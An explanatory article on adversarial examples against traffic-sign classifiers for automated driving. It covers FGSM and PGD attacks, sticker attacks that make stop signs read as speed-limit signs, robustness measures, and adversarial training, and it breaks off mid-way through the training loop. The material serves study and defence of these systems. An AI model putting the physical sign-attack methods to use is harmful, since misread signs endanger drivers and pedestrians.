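# Adversarial training of image classifiers for automated driving, with robustness as a training objective

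## How does a driving image classifier learn, and how can an image deceive it?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to deceive. During training, an algorithm alters the images so that the network mislabels them, and the network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, which are programs that give an image one label from a fixed list. The need for it became clear in 2013, when researchers found that changes almost too small to see could make a classifier mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that the classifier mislabels it.

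Automated driving is one of the standard settings for this research. A car reads signs through a camera, and anyone who can attach a printed image to a sign can change what the camera records. An ordinary classifier is trained only to label the images in its training set correctly, and those don't include images chosen by an attacker. Adversarial training and related methods add resistance to attack to the training goal. Both attacks and defences reuse the calculation by which the network learns.

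### From camera frame to sign label

Software that reads traffic signs usually works in two stages. A detector draws a box around each sign in the camera frame. A classifier then receives the contents of the box, resized to a fixed number of pixels, and returns a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that this task, unlike many others in a car, depends on camera images alone, so a laser scanner (LiDAR) cannot correct an error.

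The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is one of two datasets that supply most of the images on which researchers attack and defend sign classifiers. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe it in *Man vs. Computer*. It contains 51,840 images in 43 classes, taken from about ten hours of daytime video on German roads. The images show more than 1,700 physical signs, with 30 images of each sign as the car passes. No sign appears in both the training and test data, so the 12,630 test images show only signs that are new to the classifier. In the 2011 competition on this dataset, a committee of convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters across the image) labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly. The average human tester managed 98.84% and the best one 99.22%. Classifying unaltered sign images therefore looked nearly solved in 2011, two years before the term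 "adversarial examples" was introduced.

The usual American source is UCSD's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, which has 7,855 annotated signs of 47 types on 6,610 video frames. Some signs are only 6 by 6 pixels. Some types appear far more often than others, and *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) notes that earlier work has therefore concentrated on the 16 most common, so two accuracy figures reported "on LISA" may describe tasks of different difficulty.

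In classifier studies, both datasets supply signs that have already been located. Detection is a separate problem, and the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which built GTSRB, runs the *German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* for it, with 900 full camera images. A classification score does not account for the chance that the detector misses the sign.

### The loss and its two gradients

Inside the classifier everything is arithmetic, and a toy version with two pixels shows most of it. Let the image be x = (x₁, x₂), with each pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let the classifier compute a score

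s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

with weights w = (2, −1) and the bias b fixed at 0. A positive score means "stop sign", a negative one "some other sign". For a picture of a stop sign with x = (0.6, 0.4), the score is 2 · 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the label is right.

Training needs a number for how bad an answer is, the *loss*. A common choice for two classes is

L = ln(1 + e^(−ys))

where y is +1 for a stop sign and −1 for anything else. The loss is close to zero when the score lies far on the correct side, and it grows as the score moves towards the wrong one. For the example it is 0.371. A plain count of errors would seem more natural, but the count is flat almost everywhere, since nudging a weight rarely changes a label. The loss responds to every nudge. It therefore has a useful *gradient*, the list of its slopes with respect to each number that went into it.

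The chain rule gives these slopes as a product: the slope of L with respect to s, times the slope of s with respect to the number in question. The first factor is −0.310 here. For the second factor, the score treats weights and pixels alike. Its slope with respect to w₁ is x₁, and its slope with respect to x₁ is w₁. Hence:

- gradient for the weights: −0.310 · (0.6, 0.4) = (−0.186, −0.124)
- gradient for the pixels: −0.310 · (2, −1) = (−0.620, 0.310)

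A training step moves the weights slightly against their gradient, which lowers the loss. With a step of 0.1 times the gradient, the weights become (2.019, −0.988) and the score of this image rises from 0.800 to 0.816. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and moves the pixels along their own gradient, which raises the loss.

A real sign classifier stacks many layers of this kind, with a simple nonlinear function between them, and produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. *Backpropagation* is the chain rule carried out from the top layer down. Suppose a layer computes z = Wh from the output h of the layer below, and the slopes g = ∂L/∂z have already come down from above. Two products follow:

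∂L/∂W = g hᵀ  and  ∂L/∂h = Wᵀ g

The training algorithm uses the first product to update the weights W. It passes the second, Wᵀg, to the layer below, multiplies it by the slope of that layer's nonlinear function, and repeats the procedure. In the lowest layer, h is the image itself, so Wᵀg is the gradient for the pixels. Ordinary training doesn't need this gradient and software usually skips it, but calculating it takes very little extra computation. Anyone who can train the network can therefore use the same backward pass to find out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to make the answer worse.

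### What the attacker may change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser, to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label they had chosen. The altered images they made for AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, were hard to tell from the originals, but the network labelled them "ostrich".

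They also compared random noise with changes chosen to fool the classifier, using handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to a person, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore mattered far more than its size. When they tested the altered digits on networks they had not attacked, those networks mislabelled between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair of networks.

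What such results mean depends on the *threat model*: the statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the network. Some limit is necessary, because an attacker who may replace a stop sign with a speed limit sign has deceived nobody when the classifier reads "speed limit". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the limit as a set S of allowed changes around each image. Most work defines the set with a norm, a measure of the size of the change δ:

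- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm)
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), the ordinary length of the change (the ℓ2 norm)

The *perturbation budget* ε is the largest perturbation allowed, and its meaning depends on the norm and the pixel scale. An ℓ∞ budget allows every pixel to change by at most ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the total change across the image, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004.

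A *white-box* attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can run the backward pass, while a *black-box* attacker has no such access. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) distinguishes black-box attacks that use the network's confidence scores, those that use only its final label, and transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the example on one network and uses it against another. Because of transfer attacks, keeping a network's details secret is a weak defence. In an early GTSRB experiment that Pavlitska and colleagues recount, Papernot and colleagues could see only the labels that a sign classifier returned. They trained a substitute network on those labels and attacked the substitute, and the altered signs also deceived the original.

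### One step and many steps

The search that Szegedy and colleagues ran was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for all the weights and ∇ₓL is the pixel gradient from backpropagation. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, +1 or −1, and each pixel then moves by the full ε. The attacker uses the full ε because an ℓ∞ budget gives every pixel its own limit and, to a first approximation, the loss rises in proportion to the move. The attacker then clips any values outside the valid range. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes a targeted attack, in which the attacker computes the loss for a chosen wrong label t and subtracts the step instead of adding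 it.

In the toy example the pixel gradient was (−0.620, 0.310), with signs (−1, +1). At ε = 0.3 the image moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7). The new score is 2 · 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the classifier now labels the stop sign "some other sign". The score fell by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|) = 0.3 · 3 = 0.9, the largest drop possible within this budget. The choice of norm matters even in this small example. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the best attack moves the image along the gradient itself, scaled to length 0.3. The score then falls only to 0.129, and the classifier still labels the image a stop sign.

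A change of 0.3 is large, but with only two pixels a smaller change would have little effect. Real images have thousands of pixel values, and Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation on this. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average size m, FGSM shifts it by εmn. The shift grows with n while the change to each pixel stays the same. A colour image of 48 by 48 pixels, the size that the winning GTSRB committee used, contains 6,912 numbers. If FGSM changes each number by one brightness step, the score shifts by about 27m. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the score by about 0.33m if the weights are equal in size. This would explain why noise was surprisingly harmless in the earlier digit experiment.

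Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easy to train. Their evidence is that an attack as crude as FGSM works. At ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Still, FGSM uses the slope at a single point, and in a deep network the slope changes along the way. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

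xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the pixel gradient at the current image and move every pixel by α, which is smaller than ε.
3. Apply the projection Π: under an ℓ∞ budget, put any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of its allowance.
4. Repeat from step 2.

With α = 0.1, three PGD steps move the toy image to (0.5, 0.5), (0.4, 0.6) and then (0.3, 0.7), with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. A fourth step would move it to (0.2, 0.8), but the projection would return it to (0.3, 0.7). PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the score is linear and its slope is the same everywhere.

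For deep networks, PGD usually ends at an image that is worse for the classifier. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not find points with much higher loss. They used handwritten digits and small photographs, and they acknowledge that gradients may miss isolated points that are more damaging.

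In *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025) ran both attacks on a small convolutional network they had trained in the ordinary way on all 47 LISA classes. The network correctly labelled 84.93% of unaltered test images (its *clean accuracy*). FGSM at ε = 0.10 reduced accuracy to 17.26%, and PGD at the same budget reduced it to 5.19%. Even with half that budget, PGD reduced accuracy to 12.40%, lower than FGSM did with the full budget.

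The budgets are harder to interpret. The network receives rescaled pixels, and the paper does not specify whether it measures ε on the original or the rescaled range. If it uses the rescaled range, a budget of 0.10 corresponds to 0.05 of the original range. The PGD runs also took ten steps of 0.02, so they could change a pixel by at most 0.20. This is quite possibly why accuracy is 4.21% at budgets of both 0.20 and 0.30, and a longer run might have lowered it further.

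### Stickers on a stop sign

FGSM and PGD assume that the attacker can write directly to the pixels, which somebody standing at the roadside cannot do. That person can change the sign, and then distance, viewing angle, light, the printer and the camera all come between the change and the classifier. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed an attack for these conditions, and it remains the best-known one on traffic signs. It finds a single pattern δ that minimises

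λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over views i of L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y\*)

M is a mask that confines the pattern to chosen areas of the sign, and λ sets how strongly the first term penalises the pattern's size. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the loss of the classifier f for the attacker's target label y\*, averaged over many views of the sign. Some views are photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are synthetic variations in cropping and brightness. T turns and stretches the pattern to match the sign in each view. Because one pattern has to work across all these views, it does not depend on a particular camera position.

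The team chose where to put the stickers by first letting the pattern cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. This showed which regions most influenced the classifier. They then shaped the stickers over those regions to look like graffiti, reasoning that people expect graffiti on signs and ignore it.

The researchers attacked two networks of their own. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and reached 91% clean accuracy on the 17 most common LISA signs. GTSRB-CNN reached 95.7% on the German data, which included American stop signs because the team had no German one to photograph. Stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle. For the drive-by tests, the team fixed a phone camera to a car, approached the sign along a straight track at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame.

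| Network | Change to the stop sign | Target label | Success, stationary | Success, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Printed poster over the whole sign | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Graffiti-like stickers | Speed limit 45 | 66.67% | no result given |
| LISA-CNN | Abstract black and white stickers | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Abstract black and white stickers | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

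A case counted as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the target label and classified the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. With 15 positions, each photograph accounts for nearly seven percentage points, so the stationary figures are coarse. The drive-by figures matter more for a vehicle. A car might classify several frames and take a majority vote, but that does not help when more than four frames in five are wrong.

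The conditions favoured the attacker in other ways. The team knew the weights of both networks, neither of which came from a production car, and cropped each image by hand before classification. When they later cropped the images semi-randomly, the abstract stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The networks still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, and misclassifying a stop sign may be dangerous even if the label isn't the attacker's target.

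The hand-cropping also left the detector out of the test, and Lu and colleagues addressed that gap in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). According to Pavlitska and colleagues, however, Lu's group soon deceived a detector, though only with large and obvious changes to the sign, and the group that designed the stickers extended its method to a detector called YOLO. Both groups attacked general-purpose object detectors in which "stop sign" was one class among many everyday objects, so their results don't show how a dedicated sign detector would have performed.

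Researchers have continued to work on stickers, often to make them less conspicuous. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) place the pattern along the rim of the sign, away from the numbers and symbols that drivers look at. They report success rates of up to 90%.

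## How is susceptibility to deception measured?

The success rates in the sticker experiments describe particular attacks on particular networks, and a better attack might have succeeded more often. Training a network for robustness, or claiming that it has any, requires a measure that depends on the network and as little as possible on the attack. Researchers use several such *susceptibility measures*. Each omits something, and two of them can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders.

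### Counting errors at a fixed budget

*Attack success rate* is the share of images for which an attack produces the label the attacker wanted or, in an untargeted attack, any wrong label. Counting images that the network mislabelled before any change attributes the network's ordinary mistakes to the attack. The sticker experiments did not count such images.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. If an attack stands in for "every change" and the success rate covers only images the network had right, the two numbers are linked:

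accuracy under attack = clean accuracy · (1 − attack success rate)

PGD reduced the LISA network's accuracy from 84.93% to 5.19%, a success rate of about 94%. The success rate alone can make a useless network look robust. A classifier that labels every image "stop sign" has a success rate of zero, because no change to an image alters its output, but its robust accuracy is only the share of stop signs in the test set.

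Both measures depend on the perturbation budget ε. An image whose predicted class changes at a hundredth of the budget counts the same as one whose class changes only near the limit, and neither measure covers perturbations larger than the budget.

### The smallest change that flips the label

A distance avoids the choice of ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier at an image x as the length of the smallest change r that alters its label k̂:

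Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂  such that  k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x)

For the two-pixel classifier of the previous section, the distance follows from the score of 0.8 and the weights (2, −1). An ℓ∞ budget of t can lower the score by at most 3t, so the score reaches zero at an ℓ∞ distance of

s / ‖w‖₁ = 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.27

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. FGSM at ε = 0.3 exceeded this distance and flipped the label. At ε = 0.25 the score would have stopped at 0.05, still on the correct side. In the ℓ2 norm the distance is s / ‖w‖₂ = 0.8 / √5 ≈ 0.36, which is why an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 was too small.

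The boundary of a deep network is curved, and no such formula exists. DeepFool applies the linear formula repeatedly:

1. Compute the score fₖ of every class for the current image, and the pixel gradient of each score.
2. Treat the network as linear. For each class k other than the original label c, the distance to the boundary is then |fₖ − f_c| / ‖∇fₖ − ∇f_c‖₂.
3. Choose the class with the smallest distance and move the image straight to that boundary.
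4. If the label has not changed, repeat from step 1. Otherwise add up the moves, lengthened by 2% so that the image ends beyond the boundary and not on it.

The algorithm usually took fewer than three rounds in the experiments. For ℓ∞ distances, it divides by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference instead. On the toy classifier, this version reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.27 in one round.

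To compare networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each change by the length of its image and average over the test set D:

ρ̂ = (1/|D|) · Σ ‖r̂(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier of the time, scored 0.0019, so a change of about one five-hundredth of the image's length was typically enough to fool it. Estimating the same quantity with FGSM gave 0.047, which would make the network look 25 times more robust. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, which gave FGSM one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled 90% of them, and measured the result in a norm FGSM is not designed for. On four smaller networks, FGSM's estimates in ℓ∞, the norm it is designed for, were still about two to three times DeepFool's.

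DeepFool is greedy, and its inventors say that it may miss the smallest change. The average has further gaps. By the definition above, an image that the network already mislabels still has a positive distance, because the distance runs from the network's own label. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, assign such images a radius of zero. They also object that the average depends heavily on which images are in the test set, since some images belong near a boundary and no good classifier would place them far from it. For a two-class linear classifier they show that the distance is a function of the loss L:

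r = −ln(e^L − 1) / ‖w‖₂

The toy loss of 0.371 gives 0.36 again. To correct for this, they divide each distance by −ln(e^L − 1), which leaves 1/‖w‖₂ for every correctly classified image, easy or hard. The proportionality is only approximate for deep networks, and they support it with experiments rather than a proof.

### Opposite rankings

Suppose that two networks label all test images correctly, and that someone knows the exact ℓ∞ distance of every image to the boundary.

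| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 6/255 for every image | 2/255 for half, 14/255 for the other half |
| Average distance | 6/255 | 8/255 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 | 100% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 | 0% | 50% |

Network B is more robust than A when measured by average distance or by robust accuracy at 8/255, but A is more robust when measured by robust accuracy at 4/255. B's average is raised by extra distance on images that were already safe from a small attack. If the stop signs are in the half of the images that flip at 2/255, that extra distance does not help the car recognise them at a junction.

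The problem is not confined to invented cases. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared networks trained in four ways on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy under PGD, converted from the error rates they report, was:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
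| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network ranks first at the smallest perturbation budget and last at the largest. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two separate sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust than the other at every budget in the first set and less robust at every budget in the second. Yet of the 22 robustness papers they found at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget.

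One recommended measure is the *robustness curve*, from *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019). For each perturbation size ε, it plots the share of images that a change no larger than ε can cause the classifier to misclassify. The curve shows both robust accuracy and the distribution of distances to misclassification, but it applies to only one norm. In one comparison of two networks, the network that was more robust under an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 was less robust under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Both budgets are common in the literature.

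### CLEVER and local slopes

DeepFool follows one path to the boundary, and a shorter one may exist. A guarantee needs a radius within which no path reaches the boundary. A *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how steeply a function can change, can give such a radius. Let g be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. If the slope of g never exceeds L near the image x, the margin cannot reach zero at a distance below g(x)/L. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove this for any ℓp norm in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For ℓ∞ changes, L is the largest ℓ1 norm of the pixel gradient of g in the neighbourhood. In the toy classifier, L = 3 and the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound of 0.8/3 equals the true distance.

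The slope of a deep network varies, and nobody can check it at every point, so Weng and colleagues estimate its maximum, L, by sampling. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, compute the gradient norm at each point and keep the largest value from each batch. To these maxima they fit a reverse Weibull distribution, one of the family that maxima should follow according to extreme value theory, and they take its upper end point as L. Their score, called CLEVER, is the margin divided by L, capped at the radius of the sampled region. Computing it for one image and one rival class requires 512,000 gradients.

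The scores were usually smaller than the changes that attacks found, often much smaller. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ∞ score was 0.002, while the better of two attacks needed 0.018. Such a gap may mean that the estimate is too cautious or that a better attack exists, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Some scores were too high, which is the dangerous kind of error. On Inception-v3, a large photograph classifier, the ℓ2 score exceeded the size of a known adversarial example for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label. A true lower bound can never exceed that size, but Weng and colleagues report that the excess was fairly small.

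Goodfellow (2018) replied in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. His counterexample adds a rounding step in front of an ordinary network. Rounding to 255 levels hardly affects an 8-bit image, but it makes the gradient zero at almost every point. CLEVER then samples only zeros and gives a fragile network a high score. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by replacing such steps with a differentiable approximation in the backward pass, which works if the evaluator knows which step to replace. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) likewise presents CLEVER as a way to estimate the local Lipschitz constant, and such an estimate does not certify robustness.

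### The certified radius

A *certified radius* is a distance within which a method can prove that the label stays the same. The method that scales best to large networks is *randomized smoothing*, which replaces the network with a vote. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, has the network label each copy, and returns the most frequent label. If that label has probability p_A under the noise, and p_A is at least one half, no ℓ2 change smaller than

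R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, the toy classifier labels about 92.4% of noisy copies "stop sign". Φ⁻¹(0.924) is about 1.43, so R ≈ 0.36, which again equals the exact ℓ2 distance. For deep networks R is usually smaller than the true distance.

The certificate covers only the vote, not the original network. It holds for changes bounded in ℓ2 norm, whereas a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount. The guarantee also has a small risk of error, α, because the method estimates p_A from a finite sample. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy receives the same label. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a version that also uses the probability of the runner-up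 label and can certify a larger radius, sometimes even when p_A is below one half.

Averaging the certified radius across images can also mislead. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that the mean radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80 as σ rose from 0.12 to 3.00, while accuracy fell. That mean doesn't reflect the lost accuracy because it excludes misclassified images. The more common *average certified radius* counts errors as zero, but *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can still mislead. The paper compares two classifiers on a balanced two-class dataset, with σ = 1 and 200 noisy copies per image. One gives every image the same label, so it is wrong on half of them, while the other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The constant classifier has the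 higher average certified radius, 0.913 compared with 0.909. With 100 copies per image, it has the lower one, 0.750 compared with 0.756.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ climbs steeply near 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of p_A. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses a simpler alternative, the *certified accuracy* at a radius r, which is the share of test images that the method labels correctly and certifies to at least r.

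### Bounds from above and below

Researchers cannot feasibly compute exact robust accuracy for networks of useful size, so they report a bound. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases.

An attack bounds robust accuracy from above. Each adversarial example it finds is a definite error. Each failure shows only that this attack, with these settings, found nothing, so the true figure may be lower. A certificate bounds robust accuracy from below, because each certified image is definitely safe, while an image without a certificate may be safe too. Hence

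certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

and for a single image

certified radius ≤ smallest flipping change ≤ change found by an attack

The lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy nearly meet for a handwritten-digit classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained for provable robustness. Its verified accuracy is at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Croce and Hein (2020) attacked it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and measured an accuracy of 93.96%, which leaves only 0.64% of the test images undecided. Its developers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, which was also a valid upper bound but a looser one. For networks not trained for certification, the lower bound is often too low to be useful.

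### AutoAttack and RobustBench

An upper bound is only as good as the attack behind it, and researchers who test their own defence have little reason to tune the attack well. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take the tuning out of their hands. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If too few steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.
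- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes, much as DeepFool does, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

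The second loss corrects a weakness of cross-entropy. If someone multiplies the toy classifier's weights by 200, every label and every distance stays the same, but the stop sign's score becomes 160. The slope of the loss is then about 10⁻⁷⁰, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In its basic form, the new loss for scores z and correct class y is

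DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The DLR loss is a ratio of differences between class scores, so multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor doesn't change it. The targeted version replaces the highest score among the wrong classes with the score of one chosen wrong class, and slightly adjusts the denominator. Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 79.67% under APGD-CE and 41.16% under targeted APGD-DLR.

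Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Later work has tried to improve on its fixed set of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses an algorithm to assemble the set.

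Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, turned the test into a public leaderboard. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞, with a separate ℓ2 ranking at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and for the ImageNet photographs 4/255 in ℓ∞. In the 2021 rules, a network must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are not zero in general.
- It contains no random component, so the same image always gets the same answer.
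- It runs no optimisation loop while classifying.

Networks that break these rules mostly make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust, and no standard test handles them reliably. Entrants must also publish a paper and share their weights. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and mark entries without shared weights as unverified. If another attack lowers a network's accuracy further, the leaderboard also shows that figure.

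AutoAttack also warns the user when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients and should rarely succeed where the gradient attacks failed, so such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading. One network prompted this warning. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.40%.

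None of these rankings involves traffic signs or stickers, and Croce and colleagues caution that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment.

### Which measures have a gradient

To train on a measure directly, an algorithm needs its slope with respect to the weights.

| Measure | How evaluators compute it | Usable gradient for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, robust accuracy, certified accuracy | Count of images | No |
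| Smallest flipping change, by DeepFool | Score differences divided by gradient norms | Yes, at almost every point, at the cost of differentiating through a gradient |
| CLEVER | Margin divided by a fitted maximum of gradient norms | In principle, but far too expensive at 512,000 samples |
| Certified radius from smoothing | Count of labels on noisy copies | No, although the exact p_A would change smoothly |

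Counts, like the plain error count in ordinary training, do not provide a useful gradient. Training methods therefore replace them with a *surrogate loss*, a differentiable substitute.

The toy classifier's ℓ∞ distance, s/(|w₁| + |w₂|), has a usable gradient. Its slopes are 0.11 for w₁ and 0.22 for w₂, so the fastest way to increase the distance is mainly to move the negative weight, w₂, closer to zero. Ordinary training on the same image changes w₁ and w₂ in a ratio of 0.19 to 0.12, so it changes the positive weight more. Multiplying both weights by ten would cut the loss from 0.371 to 0.0003 but leave the distance at 0.27.

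## How are adversarial examples fed into backpropagation?

Multiplying the weights by ten raises the loss from 0.744 to 1.313, rather than lowering it, on the FGSM version of the stop sign, which the toy classifier mislabels. Adversarial training uses this difference by computing the ordinary loss on attacked images. Other methods, such as TRADES, also change the loss itself.

### Stored examples, a mixed loss and a min-max problem

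The simplest procedure is to retrain on a stored set of adversarial images. A developer trains a network, attacks it once, adds the altered images to the training data and trains it again. Running the attack only once saves computation, but the images soon become outdated because the attack follows the pixel gradient, which depends on the weights. Once retraining has changed the weights, the stored images no longer show where the network is weakest.

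In a test by Mądry and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images and 86.0% of seven-step PGD examples built against an ordinarily trained copy of the network. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% on seven-step PGD examples built against the network itself, and to 45.8% with 20 steps. Tramèr and colleagues had trained networks on examples taken from other, similar networks, but Mądry and colleagues report that PGD still reliably finds new examples against networks trained that way.

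Goodfellow and colleagues avoided the problem by renewing the examples at every training step. They minimised a weighted sum of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" set α to 0.5 without tuning it. FGSM needs only one extra backward pass, which made it practical to use during training. On handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still mislabelled 86% to 90% of FGSM examples.

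In this experiment, the retrained network mislabelled 19.6% of the examples built against the original network and 17.9% of fresh ones built against itself, so the old examples were no easier for it. But both figures come from FGSM, and a stronger attack on the new weights might have found many more errors.

Mądry and colleagues dropped the term for unaltered images and stated the goal as a *min-max problem*:

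min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training images, and S is again the set of allowed changes. The inner problem is to find the most damaging change to each image, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low even after that change. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work around 1940. If ρ is close to zero, hardly any allowed change to these images can cause an error, whichever attack someone uses. FGSM training approximates the inner maximum with one step, and PGD usually approximates it more closely.

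### The training loop

With PGD as the attack, the algorithm repeats these steps for every batch of training images:

1. Take a batch of images x with their correct labels y.
2. With the weights fixed, run K steps of PGD from a random point within the budget. This gives each image a change δ.
3. Run the network forward on x + δ and backward to the weights, treating δ as a constant.
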